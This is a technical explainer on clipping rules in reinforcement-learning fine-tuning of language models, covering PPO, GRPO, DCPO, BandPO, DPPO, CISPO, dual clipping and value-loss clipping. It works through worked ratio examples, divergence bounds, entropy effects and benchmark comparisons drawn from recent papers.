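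Some of the gains may come from how researchers measure the starting score. Shao and colleagues' presentation reports that replacing the test prompt with meaningless placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% without any training. A model this sensitive to its prompt can appear to improve a lot when it has only learned to use a better format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the scores reported in a list of papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized evaluations to show discrepancies.

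*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. The entropy results are better supported than either explanation of the accuracy gains. Under random rewards and symmetric clipping, entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, but accuracy improved mostly in the Qwen models. Lower entropy alone can't explain that difference, although it might help a model whose most common way of answering is also its most accurate.

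### Whether higher entropy is worth having

Preserving entropy might have a cost if a policy becomes accurate by becoming certain. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, studied 11 models from four families, without a KL penalty. In the first 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models achieved 76% of their eventual improvement. The relationship between performance R and entropy H closely followed

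R = −a·exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Performance has a ceiling of b − a, which the policy reaches when its entropy is zero. If entropy starts at 0.5, a fall to 0.1 already yields 84% of the available improvement, since exp(0.5), exp(0.1) and exp(0) are 1.65, 1.11 and 1. On this reading, a policy that loses its entropy early has used up most of what training could give it.

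The curve describes runs without intervention, so it can't show that losing entropy causes the improvement. Learning the right answers both lowers entropy and raises accuracy. Cui and colleagues' remedies suggest that the relationship between entropy and accuracy is not fixed. Clip-Cov, which Verma also used, removes the gradient of selected tokens, while KL-Cov puts a KL penalty on the same kind of tokens instead. On the *Recipe* page for these methods in verl, an open-source training library, Cui and colleagues report average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

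The value of higher entropy also depends on how someone uses the model. If a policy solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, mean@32 for that problem is 10%, but pass@32 is about 97%. The extra attempts help only if a program or a person can pick out a correct answer. For a chatbot that gives one answer, mean@k is the relevant measure, and Park and colleagues found no clear benefit on that measure.

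Variety is more valuable while training continues, because GRPO can learn only from prompts with both correct and incorrect responses. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight responses has a 34% chance of including a correct one. If entropy collapse cuts the success rate to 0.5%, the chance is about 4%, and nearly all the computation on that prompt is wasted. A higher pass@k during training can therefore lead to a higher mean@k later, although Park and colleagues' runs were too short to test this.

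Entropy is a poor guide to which algorithm performs better. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods for RLVR on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. GTPO reduced entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of MATH-500 when it always chose the most likely next token. DAPO scored highest on that measure, with 77.2%, but two other methods had a higher pass@64. Neither ranking matched the ranking by entropy.

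Clip-Cov did not guarantee stability either. In the same comparison, the MATH-500 accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model trained with it fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, as its responses grew until they hit the length limit. Conversely, *What Broke & Why* reports that some low-entropy runs were learning productively, and it recommends reading entropy alongside validation accuracy. The strong correlation between entropy and pass@32 in the GSM8K grid came from varying only the clip range on one model, so it can help with tuning that range but doesn't provide a target entropy for other runs.

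## Why one ratio range treats rare and common tokens differently

Changing ε_low or ε_high widens or narrows the range for every token, whatever its probability. But the ratio measures relative change, and the harm an update can do may depend more on how much probability it moves between tokens.

With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.003 has a ratio of 3. This is above the upper limit of 1.2, so the clip removes the token's gradient, although its probability has risen by only 0.002. A token with a negative advantage whose probability falls from 0.90 to 0.75 has a ratio of 0.83. This is still above the lower limit of 0.8, so training keeps pushing the token down, although its probability has fallen by 0.15, which is 75 times as large a change.

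*DAPO* used a similar comparison to argue for a higher upper bound, but a higher bound still applies the same ratio to every token. Letting a token with probability 0.001 triple would require an ε_high of 2. The upper clip could then never act on a token with a probability above one third, because tripling that probability would take it past 1.

### The argument from total variation

Qi and colleagues base their objection on the theory behind TRPO, which limits a divergence between whole distributions. One such divergence is total variation (TV), half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all tokens. It can also be written in terms of the ratio:

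TV = ½ · E[ |r − 1| ]

The average E is over tokens drawn from the old policy, so a rare token adds little to it even when its ratio is large. In the example, the rare token adds 0.001 to the total variation and the common one adds 0.075. PPO tests the ratio of each drawn token separately, without weighting it by the token's probability under the old policy.

Qi and colleagues also derive a lower bound on how much a language model improves in an update. For responses of up to T tokens and rewards no larger than ξ, the improvement is at least the gain that the surrogate objective predicts, minus

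2ξ · T(T − 1) · D²

where D is the largest total variation at any position. This supports measuring moved probability, but it doesn't justify the thresholds people use. The predicted gain can't exceed 2ξTD, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if D is below 1/(T − 1), which is about 0.001 for 1,000 tokens. The paper's experiments use TV thresholds of 0.15 and 0.2. Those values are as empirical as PPO's ε.

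### DCPO: bounds from the old probability

Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *DCPO*, compute separate bounds for each token from its old probability q. They start from the extra variance that importance sampling adds to the gradient, and limit each token's contribution to it:

|r − 1| · r·q ≤ ε

Since |r − 1|·q is the moved probability, the left side is that amount multiplied by r. Solving for r gives the bounds:

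½ + ½√( max(1 − 4ε_low/q, 0) ) ≤ r ≤ ½ + ½√( 1 + 4ε_high/q )

The team set ε_low to 0.16 and ε_high to 0.2 so that the bounds match PPO's usual range for very likely tokens. At an old probability of 0.01, the upper bound is ½ + ½√81, or 5. The ratio is also capped at 10, which is the tighter limit when the old probability is below about 0.002.

The lower bound is less well justified than the upper one. For ratios below 1, r(1 − r) is never more than ¼, so any token with an old probability under 0.64 satisfies the inequality however far its probability falls. The formula sets the lower bound to 0.5 for these tokens, but the variance argument doesn't require that limit. A token at 0.60 can therefore drop to 0.30 before the clip acts, compared with 0.48 under the fixed range. DCPO was meant to give rare tokens more room, but it also gives more room to this token, which the policy chooses most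 of the time.

Yang and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, with 16 optimizer steps per batch. The table gives mean@32 averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the easier AMC 2023.

| Model | GRPO | DAPO | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 32.0 | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.0 | 23.1 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.6 | 42.4 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3 | 38.9 | 39.0 |

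DCPO clearly beat DAPO on only one of the four models. Besides changing the clip, DCPO standardizes rewards using earlier responses to the same prompt and averages the loss differently. When each change was added to GRPO separately on the 7-billion-parameter model, the new clip alone beat GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, but so did the new loss averaging alone. All these versions also dropped the KL penalty. The clip probably helped that model, but I wouldn't try to estimate by how much.

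### BandPO and DPPO: bounds from a divergence limit

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BandPO*, start from a limit δ on the divergence between the old and new distributions. For each sampled token, they calculate the highest and lowest ratios that any distribution within the limit could give it. This looks like a search over the whole vocabulary, but they prove that the extreme distribution always scales the other tokens by one common factor. Only the ratio is then unknown. For the KL divergence, the two bounds are the solutions of

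−q·log r − (1 − q)·log( (1 − r·q) / (1 − q) ) = δ

The equation has no simple closed-form solution, so the program finds the bounds numerically. Li and colleagues list this extra computation as a limitation and suggest storing the bounds in a table.

Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), the method of Qi and colleagues, tests the divergence directly. It removes a token's gradient if the token has moved in the direction its advantage favors and the divergence exceeds δ. Storing the full distribution for every position would take too much memory, so DPPO treats all tokens except the sampled one as a single alternative. If the sampled token's current probability is p, the two estimates are

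TV: |p − q|

KL: q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

Substituting r·q for p turns the KL estimate into the left side of the BandPO equation. If δ and the old probabilities are the same, BandPO and the KL version of DPPO therefore remove the gradient from exactly the same tokens. Both papers mostly use δ = 0.05 for KL. BandPO also doesn't need its numerical solver, because a program can compute the KL estimate from the current probability and compare it with δ.

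*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the TV version as an ordinary clip with bounds of 1 − δ/q and 1 + δ/q. The table compares the rules at their usual settings, and its last two columns cover the opening example. "None" means no possible ratio reaches the bound.

| Rule | Bounds at 0.01 | Bounds at 0.9 | Rise from 0.001 to 0.003 | Fall from 0.90 to 0.75 |
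|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed range, ε = 0.2 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.8 and none | Gradient removed | Gradient kept |
| DCPO | 0.5 and 5.0 | 0.77 and none | Gradient kept | Gradient kept |
| BandPO or DPPO, KL 0.05 | 0.0025 and 7.8 | 0.87 and 1.08 | Gradient kept | Gradient removed |
| DPPO, TV 0.2 | None and 21 | 0.78 and none | Gradient kept | Gradient kept |

All the new rules loosen the limit on rare tokens, but only the KL rule tightens it on common ones. With a fixed lower bound of 0.8 on the ratio, a token loses its gradient once its probability falls by a fifth, which is always an absolute drop of less than 0.2. A TV threshold of 0.2 is therefore looser than the fixed range for every token whose probability falls. Qi and colleagues give a fall from 0.99 to 0.80 as an example of a dangerous update that PPO permits, but their TV rule also permits it at this threshold because the drop is 0.19.

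Good results from the TV version would suggest that the fixed range restricts rare tokens too much, but they couldn't show that it is too loose for common ones.

Neither rule detects changes among the tokens the policy didn't sample. In the earlier example where "Canberra" stayed at 0.2 while "Melbourne" fell from 0.3 to 0.001, both DPPO estimates are zero. Qi and colleagues also tested a version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens separately. It would detect this change but performed about the same as the simpler one.

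### How the divergence rules perform

Li and colleagues compared BandPO with GRPO on four models, using four optimizer steps per batch and running each experiment three times. They also tested a relaxed version that keeps the wide bounds for rare tokens but gives likely tokens the same room as clip-higher. The scores are mean@32, averaged over the same three competitions as above.

| Model | GRPO | Clip-higher | Relaxed BandPO | BandPO |
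|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | 39.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.6 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | 50.6 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.2 | 47.4 |

BandPO did best on all four models. The relaxed version separates the effect of giving rare tokens more room from the effect of limiting common tokens more tightly. On the two smaller models, the extra room made almost no difference compared with clip-higher, and nearly all the gain came from the tighter limit. On the 7-billion-parameter model, most of the gain came from the extra room. There is therefore some evidence for both halves of the objection, but the differences are small and the main results don't include the spread between runs.

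The choice of δ also mattered. With limits of 0.03 and 0.10, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 20.4 and 20.3, slightly below its score with clip-higher. The team's preferred limit, 0.05, was the best of three values on these benchmarks, whereas clip-higher had only one setting, 0.28. On the 7-billion-parameter model, all three limits beat clip-higher.

BandPO changed which tokens the clip affects. On the 3-billion-parameter model, it clipped about as many tokens as ordinary GRPO, but its upper bound almost never affected tokens with probabilities below 0.2. Under the fixed ranges, such tokens made up about a fifth of all clipped tokens. Entropy settled at around 0.2 with BandPO and 0.02 with ordinary GRPO. Clip-higher also kept entropy from collapsing.

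Qi and colleagues also tested DPPO with different thresholds on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. With either TV thresholds from 0.10 to 0.20 or KL thresholds from 0.05 to 0.15, DPPO beat GRPO at each of the several upper bounds they tried for GRPO. But they kept GRPO's lower bound at 0.8 throughout, and their results suggest that this bound matters more for learning speed than the upper one. When they removed only the lower bound for tokens with probability below 0.1 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model learned much faster at first, until entropy collapsed. The comparison doesn't show how well GRPO would do with a lower bound below 0.8.

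DPPO also scored higher than GRPO outside mathematics, in a test that used a reward model trained on human preferences. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges answers against those of a reference model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 59.4% before training, 77.1% after GRPO and 80.9% after DPPO. These scores come from step 150, because later checkpoints scored worse on AlpacaEval even as their reward rose. By step 150, DPPO had reached a reward of 51.3 and GRPO 36.7. Part of DPPO's advantage may therefore come from having raised its reward faster, and comparing the two at equal reward would help to settle this.

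Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without clipping on 1,460 problems it could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Training collapsed, and they traced the collapse to a small share of updates. Training became stable when they blocked only updates on negative-advantage tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. Blocking only updates on those whose probability had fallen by at least 0.8 wasn't enough.

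This is good evidence that large falls in probability are dangerous, but it doesn't favor a divergence test over a ratio test. A token whose probability has fallen by 0.5 has a ratio of at most 0.5, so an ordinary lower bound of 0.8 would block the same updates.

A better argument for DPPO is that the mismatch between generation and training software distorts the ratios of rare tokens but changes their absolute probabilities much less. In the same experiment, DPPO was stable when it measured movement from the probabilities that the generation software had recorded and collapsed when it measured it from recomputed ones, which conflicts with the common advice to recompute them. If the recorded probabilities are the right starting point, a rule that tolerates small absolute errors has a practical advantage over a ratio clip.

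### Keeping a gradient beyond the bound

CISPO, which MiniMax introduced with its MiniMax-M1 model in 2025, keeps every token in the update. It multiplies the gradient of a token's log-probability by

min(r, C) · A

where C is a cap on the weight. With a cap of 3, the token that rose from 0.001 to 0.003 keeps a weight of 3, and would still have a weight of 3 if its ratio reached 10. CISPO therefore limits how hard each token pushes in one step, but not how far its probability can move over several steps.

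In experiments by Qi and colleagues, CISPO still collapsed in the 1.5-billion-parameter test and in one of the large mixture-of-experts runs, and its AIME 2025 accuracy declined on an 8-billion-parameter model. The large DPPO runs also capped the weight at 5, so the main difference between the two methods there was DPPO's divergence test. But these results come from the developers of DPPO, which competes with CISPO.

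Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, replace the clip with a quadratic penalty taken from *Simple Policy Optimization*:

r·A − ( |A| / 2ε ) · (r − 1)²

This objective is highest at a ratio of 1 + ε when the advantage is positive and 1 − ε when it is negative, so it prefers the same range as PPO, but its gradient differs. With ε = 0.2, the gradient for a token with positive advantage has half its usual strength at a ratio of 1.1, is zero at 1.2, and pulls the ratio back at 1.3.

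The penalty made training more stable with many passes over each batch. On Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, GRPO became unstable at around eight passes per batch and collapsed by 16 in most configurations. The version with the penalty learned more slowly at first but stayed stable and reached similar accuracy.

They also used the penalty for RLHF on Llama3-8B, where the baseline was a clipped loss without a value model. The penalty scored 11.3 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, compared with 7.3 for the clip, and 55.6 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, compared with 47.0. The clip scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended answers, at 21.8 compared with 20.1.

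The penalty still depends on relative change, so it doesn't answer the objection about rare tokens and may make the problem worse. At a ratio of 3, the rare token in the example gets a gradient nine times as strong as the unclipped one, in the opposite direction. Yao and colleagues point out that this opposing gradient has no upper limit as the old probability approaches zero. They multiply the penalty by the old probability, which makes it depend on the absolute change in probability instead. With a threshold of 0.2, the rare token then keeps 99% of its gradient, and the token that fell from 0.90 to 0.75 keeps 25%. Four of this paper's authors also worked on DPPO, so the paper isn't an independent check of that method.

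### The case for a fixed range

A fixed range takes two numbers and needs no computation beyond the ratio. DCPO and the simple form of DPPO add little computation, because they use only probabilities that the program already has. The fixed range's more important advantage is that many teams have trained models with it, on different tasks and with both PPO and GRPO, so its failures are relatively well known. Most results for the newer rules come from their own developers and cover mathematics and models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. The DCPO, BandPO and DPPO experiments also omit a value model, so their results may not carry over to PPO.

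Limiting relative change slows the growth of rare tokens, which gives training more chances to correct one that appeared in a right answer by luck. Under a TV threshold of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can reach 0.21 in one round and 0.61 in three before it loses its gradient. With an upper ratio bound of 1.28, it needs at least 16 rounds to pass 0.5.

The TV rule also never blocks the fall of a token whose old probability is below 0.2, so a few unlucky samples could nearly eliminate it in a single round, and the policy would then rarely sample it again. With a lower bound of 0.8 on the ratio, the token's own loss term stops pushing its probability down once it has fallen by a fifth. *DAPO* kept that bound for this reason. Qi and colleagues saw entropy collapse after removing it for rare tokens, which suggests that the risk is real.

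## Dual clipping: limiting the loss on tokens that should become less likely

The ordinary clip does not limit the gradient when a token has a negative advantage and its ratio has risen. At a ratio of 50, the token contributes a gradient 50 times as large as it would at a ratio of 1.

Dual clipping adds a floor to the objective for tokens with negative advantage:

max( min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)·A ), c·A )

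The constant c must be greater than 1, and a common value is 3. The ordinary clipping rule still applies to tokens with positive advantage. The table shows examples for three ratios, with A = −1, ε = 0.2 and c = 3. "Push" is the factor that multiplies the gradient of the token's log-probability.

| Ratio | Ordinary loss | Ordinary push | Loss with dual clipping | Push with dual clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
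| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 downward | 1.1 | 1.1 downward |
| 2 | 2 | 2 downward | 2 | 2 downward |
| 10 | 10 | 10 downward | 3 | None |

At a ratio of 10, the loss stays at 3 even if the token's probability changes a little, so its gradient is zero. The token has become ten times as likely when training should have made it less likely, and its own loss no longer helps reverse this. CISPO caps the weight on the gradient instead of the loss, so with a cap of 3 it would keep pushing this token's probability down with a strength of 3.

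The token's probability can still come back down later. Updates from other tokens may bring its ratio back below 3, and the ratio returns to 1 at the start of the next round. If the token's probability rose from 0.02 to 0.2, the policy will sample it ten times as often in that context, and every new sample with a negative advantage will push that probability down.

With c = 3, the rule can act only on tokens whose old probability was below one third.

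### A game agent trained on old data

*Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced dual clipping for training agents to play one-on-one matches in *Honor of Kings*, a battle game in which each player tries to destroy the other's base. For each playable character, 18,000 CPU cores generated games and 48 GPUs updated the network. The games passed through a storage pool, so a training batch could contain actions chosen by several earlier versions of the policy.

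Ye and colleagues argued that ordinary PPO fails on such data. An action with a negative advantage can have a huge ratio, which adds unbounded variance to the update and makes it hard for the policy to converge. They set ε to 0.2 and c to 3.

Their agents beat five professional players, losing only one game to them, and won 2,096 of 2,100 matches against the public. But these results can't show whether dual clipping helped, because the paper reports no run without it. The team's experiments tested the effects of removing three parts of the network and of varying the length of the recorded games and the point at which games started. The team says that dual clipping ensures convergence but doesn't prove it.

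### How ratios become so large in language models

The ratio can grow over a batch when the optimizer takes several steps on it. With eight steps per batch, a token's ratio reaches 3 by the last step if its probability grows by 17% in each of the seven earlier updates, and 10 if it grows by 39%. Such growth is easier for rare tokens, because a rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 takes very little probability from other tokens.

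The probability of a token with a negative advantage can rise because updates on other tokens change the same weights, and GRPO makes this more likely. Liu and Chen (2026), in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, give an example of two responses, one correct and one wrong, that differ only in their last token. The shared opening gets a positive advantage in the correct response and a negative one in the wrong response. If the correct response comes up in an earlier minibatch, the update raises the probability of that opening, and the shared tokens in the wrong response then have ratios above 1.

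Very large ratios should still be rare in fresh data. The expected ratio is exactly 1 if the denominator comes from the policy that sampled the tokens. This is because multiplying each token's old probability by its ratio gives its new probability, and the new probabilities sum to 1. The expected share of tokens with a ratio of 10 or more therefore can't exceed one tenth. In a GRPO run on Qwen3-4B-Base, Liu and Chen measured an average ratio of 1.0002. Only 0.215% of tokens had a ratio above 1.2, but the largest ratio was about 40.5.

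Old data complicate this, because the denominator may come from a different policy than the one that wrote the text. In asynchronous training, people use the word "ratio" for two different quantities, which a simple product connects:

π / π_gen = ( π / π_start ) × ( π_start / π_gen )

Here π is the token's current probability, π_gen is the probability the text-generation engine gave it when sampling, and π_start is the probability the training software computes for it just before the first optimizer step on the batch. The last factor reflects both the updates made since the text was generated and any numerical differences between the engine and the training software.

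Suppose the engine gave a token a probability of 0.002, the trainer recomputed it as 0.01 at the start of the round, and a few steps later it is 0.012. The token's ratio is 6 relative to the engine but 1.2 relative to the recomputed old policy, because the current round has raised its probability by only 20%. If the token's advantage is negative, dual clipping with c = 3 removes its gradient when the code uses the ratio of 6, but not when it uses the ratio of 1.2.

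*AsyncWebRL* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two factors when training agents to use websites. It clipped only the movement since the start of the update and kept the other factor as an unclipped weight. This roughly halved how often the clip acted and made rewards rise much faster, but it doesn't limit the total weight. In the example, the token with negative advantage would still push with a strength of 6. There is still a reason to limit the negative side, and *AsyncWebRL* also uses a dual clip for negative advantages.

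Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, went further and left the probabilities from vLLM, the generation engine, out of the ratio. Those probabilities were not numerically stable, so the team recomputed the old log-probabilities with the training software. They trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on text that volunteers' computers had generated two rounds earlier, with eight optimizer steps per batch.

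The ratio then starts at 1 for every batch, so the delay and the mismatch between engines don't affect it directly. The delay can still contribute to large ratios indirectly, because a batch may contain a token that was plausible under the older policy but has a probability of only 0.0001 under the current one. An increase of 0.0009 is enough to multiply that probability by ten.

### INTELLECT-2's version and the library defaults

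Jaghouar and colleagues were concerned about ratios of a hundred or more, which can cause huge losses and gradients on tokens with negative advantage. Their two-sided clip adds an upper bound δ to the ratio in the unclipped product:

min( min(r, δ)·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

They set δ to 4 and ε to 0.2. With A = −1 and r = 10, the two products are −4 and −1.2, so the objective is −4 and the gradient is zero. As long as δ is above 1 + ε, this rule is identical to dual clipping with c = δ. Positive advantages don't need a separate case because the ordinary upper clip takes effect before the ratio reaches δ. If δ were 1.1, tokens with positive advantages would lose their gradient at a ratio of 1.1 instead of 1.2, although δ is meant to limit only the loss on tokens with negative advantages.

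Jaghouar and colleagues say that training "stabilized significantly" with the two-sided clip, but they give no measurement of its effect. It didn't solve all their stability problems. In larger models, gradient norms and the clip ratio kept rising during training. Entropy fell at first but began to rise after about 150 steps, and the model then collapsed in all of their ablation runs. The final recipe also limited the norm of the whole gradient to 0.1, so we can't tell from the main run's success how much the two-sided clip contributed.

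Gradient-norm clipping can't replace dual clipping. If one token with a ratio of 100 dominates the gradient, scaling down the whole gradient shortens the step without changing its direction, so the other tokens in the batch still contribute almost nothing. Dual clipping removes the dominant token's gradient, so the other tokens determine the step.

Whether a run uses dual clipping may depend on its software. verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* page lists the constant as `clip_ratio_c`, with a default of 3.0. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* and the GRPO settings in EasyDeL include an optional bound called `delta`, which is off by default. Two papers that describe their baseline as ordinary GRPO may therefore have treated tokens with negative advantage differently.

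The code must also apply the extra limit only where the advantage is negative. DI-engine's *Source code for ding.rl_utils.ppo* includes this check for discrete actions, such as tokens, but not for continuous ones, such as a robot's joint movements. Without the check, if the advantage is 1 and c = 3, the ordinary objective can't exceed 1.2, so the maximum is always 3. The objective is then constant for every action with a positive advantage, and those actions get no gradient. Dual clipping is off by default in DI-engine, and the missing check doesn't affect language models, but a similar mistake in code for tokens would stop training from reinforcing good tokens.

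### Testing dual clipping on a language model

There is little direct evidence from language models. Liu and Chen trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the DAPO mathematics problems with GRPO, changing only the clipping rule between runs. All runs used the same random seed, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and four optimizer steps per batch. They also tested their own method, ABC-GRPO, which limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2 whatever the sign of the advantage.

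In the table, the upper limit applies to tokens with negative advantage, and the floor to tokens with positive advantage. A token beyond either limit has no gradient. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023.

| Version | Upper limit, negative advantage | Floor, positive advantage | mean@64 | pass@64 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | None | 34.5 | 59.4 | 0.036 |
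| Dual clipping, c = 3 | 3 | None | 34.5 | 61.7 | 0.032 |
| Dual clipping, c = 1.2 | 1.2 | None | 37.7 | 67.2 | – |
| ABC-GRPO | 1.2 | 0.8 | 38.3 | 70.3 | 0.39 |
| ABC-GRPO, looser upper limit | 1.3 | 0.8 | 33.7 | – | 0.045 |
| ABC-GRPO, looser floor | 1.2 | 0.7 | 30.6 | – | 0.776 |

The usual constant of 3 made almost no difference. Mean@64 was the same as GRPO's at the end of training and within 0.8 points of it at each of the four earlier checkpoints. Pass@64 was 2.3 points higher, or about two more AIME problems solved.

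A limit of c = 1.2 did much better, but it removes most of the corrective gradient that the minimum in PPO was meant to preserve. A token with negative advantage whose probability has doubled is no longer pushed down at all, whereas with c = 3 it is still pushed down strongly.

Liu and Chen's results contradict their explanation for GRPO's low entropy. They attribute it to the rare extreme ratios, since a token at a ratio of 40 gets a push 40 times the normal strength. But dual clipping at 3 removes all of these extreme pushes, and entropy stayed as low as under GRPO. ABC-GRPO with the looser limit of 1.3 also had nearly the same entropy as GRPO. If these differences are reliable, the low entropy came from tokens with ratios only slightly above 1.2.

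The direction of the entropy change fits the analysis by Park and colleagues, because the tighter limit removes updates that would mostly make unlikely tokens even less likely.

The differences in accuracy may not be reliable, however. With an upper limit of 1.2, mean@64 was 37.7 with no floor, 30.6 with a floor of 0.7 and 38.3 with a floor of 0.8. A floor of 0.7 lies between the other two settings, so there is no obvious reason for it to score more than 7 points below both. Variation between runs could explain this, as well as a gap of 3 or 4 points between caps. The paper reports that ABC-GRPO beats dual clipping at 3 with p = 0.001, but there was only one training run per setting, so the test cannot measure how much the result would change with another seed.

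ABC-GRPO with all its limits at 0.2 is also the same as PPO's clipped product without the minimum. That objective failed on every robot task in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*. The two results may be compatible because ratios moved much less in the language model. If few tokens leave the range in the wrong direction, removing their gradient does less harm. Dropping the minimum could therefore become riskier with more steps per batch or a higher learning rate.

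Li and colleagues object that constants like c lack a clear theoretical basis and are hard to tune. The experiments on Qwen3-4B-Base give some support to the second objection, since a limit of 3 had little effect and most attempts to tighten ABC-GRPO's limits below 0.2 made training diverge.

These experiments also did not test PPO with a value model. Liu and Chen expect PPO to need the extra limit less, because its advantages can distinguish a good step in a failed response from the mistake that made it fail. That is plausible, but value models also make errors, and PPO can produce large ratios from old data just as GRPO can. For now, the best argument for c = 3 is that it can protect a run from an occasional extreme token with little downside, since it has no effect on a run whose ratios never reach 3.

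### Whether positive-advantage tokens have the wrong weights

Dual clipping doesn't change how PPO treats tokens with positive advantage. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), who developed the ASPO method, argue that the ordinary rule weights those tokens wrongly, which leads to overfitting, repetitive output and entropy collapse.

Such a mismatch can arise because the gradient is scaled by r. Among tokens with negative advantage, this gives the most weight to those that most need correcting, but among tokens with positive advantage it does the opposite. The gradient for a good token whose probability has halved is multiplied by 0.5, while the gradient for one that has already become 15% more likely is multiplied by 1.15, more than twice as much.

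Using 1/r as the weight for good tokens would reverse this order, with pushes of 2 and 0.87. But 1/r grows without limit as r approaches zero, so a good token that had fallen to a hundredth of its old probability would get a push 100 times the usual size. Dual clipping solves the same kind of problem for negative advantages, and this rule would need a second cap. Wang, Liu and colleagues call their remedy Asymmetric Dual-Clipping. By their own assessment, it prevents premature convergence, makes training more stable and improves performance.

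The main argument for keeping r is that it is the importance-sampling correction. Changing the weight to 1/r removes this correction but helps the probabilities of good tokens recover faster.

The choice matters little for most tokens because their ratios are close to 1; at a ratio of 0.98, for example, the two weights are 0.98 and 1.02. In Liu and Chen's GRPO run, good tokens with ratios below 0.8 made up only about 8% of the out-of-range tokens with a nonzero advantage. A weight mismatch is therefore more likely to matter when the data are old or each batch gets many optimizer steps.

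ABC-GRPO's floor removes the gradient on good tokens whose probability has fallen, instead of strengthening it. When Liu and Chen added only this floor to GRPO, mean@64 fell by 1.9 points and pass@64 rose by 2.5. Adding it to a version that already had the upper limit of 1.2 raised mean@64 by 0.6 points and pass@64 by 3.1. With one run per setting, these differences are too small to show whether such tokens need a stronger gradient or none.

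## Value-loss clipping: how it works and whether it helps

Value-loss clipping limits how far PPO moves the value model's predictions on one batch. It is separate from the policy clip, and a run can use either one alone.

For a given token, write V for the value model's current prediction, V_old for the prediction that the program recorded when it collected the batch, and R for the training target, which is the estimated return. Ordinary training minimizes (V − R)². Value-loss clipping replaces this with

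max( (V − R)², (clip(V, V_old − ε_v, V_old + ε_v) − R)² )

Once a prediction has moved more than ε_v towards its target, moving closer no longer reduces the loss. If it has moved away from the target, the plain squared error is larger than the clipped one, so training keeps correcting the prediction.

Suppose the old prediction was 0.1, the target is 1 and ε_v is 0.2, so the range runs from −0.1 to 0.3.

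| Current prediction | Plain squared error | Clipped squared error | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | Pushes the prediction up |
| 0.35 | 0.4225 | 0.49 | Zero |
| −0.15 | 1.3225 | 1.21 | Pushes the prediction up |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.49 | Zero |
| 1.8 | 0.64 | 0.49 | Pushes the prediction down |

When the prediction is 0.35, the clipped error is the squared distance from the bound of 0.3 to the target. This error stays at 0.49 when the prediction changes a little, so the gradient is zero. When the prediction is −0.15, the unclipped error is larger, so the loss uses it and learning continues.

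The row for 1.5 shows a side effect. Every prediction between 0.3 and 1.7 is closer to the target than the bound is, so the gradient is zero throughout that interval. If updates from other tokens push the prediction past the target to 1.5, this token's loss provides no gradient to bring it back until the next batch.

The range moves with each new batch, so the rule slows the value model's learning without stopping it. If the clip held the prediction exactly at its bound each time, the prediction would rise from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then reach the target of 1 in the fifth batch.

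### Which tokens the value clip can affect

The clip never removes a token's gradient if the target is within ε_v of the old prediction. If the target in the example above is 0.2, a prediction of 0.35 is 0.15 from the target and the bound is only 0.1 from it. The plain error is therefore larger, so the loss uses it and the token keeps its gradient. The same is true for any prediction outside the range.

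PPO code usually computes the target by adding the token's advantage, before any normalization, to the old prediction. The distance between target and old prediction is then the size of the advantage, so the value clip can act only on tokens with

|A| > ε_v

These are the tokens whose outcome differed most from the prediction. Their number depends on the GAE parameter λ. With λ = 1, the target is the return that followed, so if rewards are 0 or 1 and the old prediction was between 0.2 and 0.8, the target is more than 0.2 away from that prediction whether the answer was right or wrong. With a lower λ, the target is usually closer to the old prediction. Some recipes use different values of λ for the policy and the value model, and the relevant advantage is then the one computed with the value model's λ.

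At the first step on a batch, V equals V_old, so the value clip, like the policy clip, has no effect. A run that updates the value model only once per batch therefore never clips the value loss, as long as the recorded predictions match those the model computes during training.

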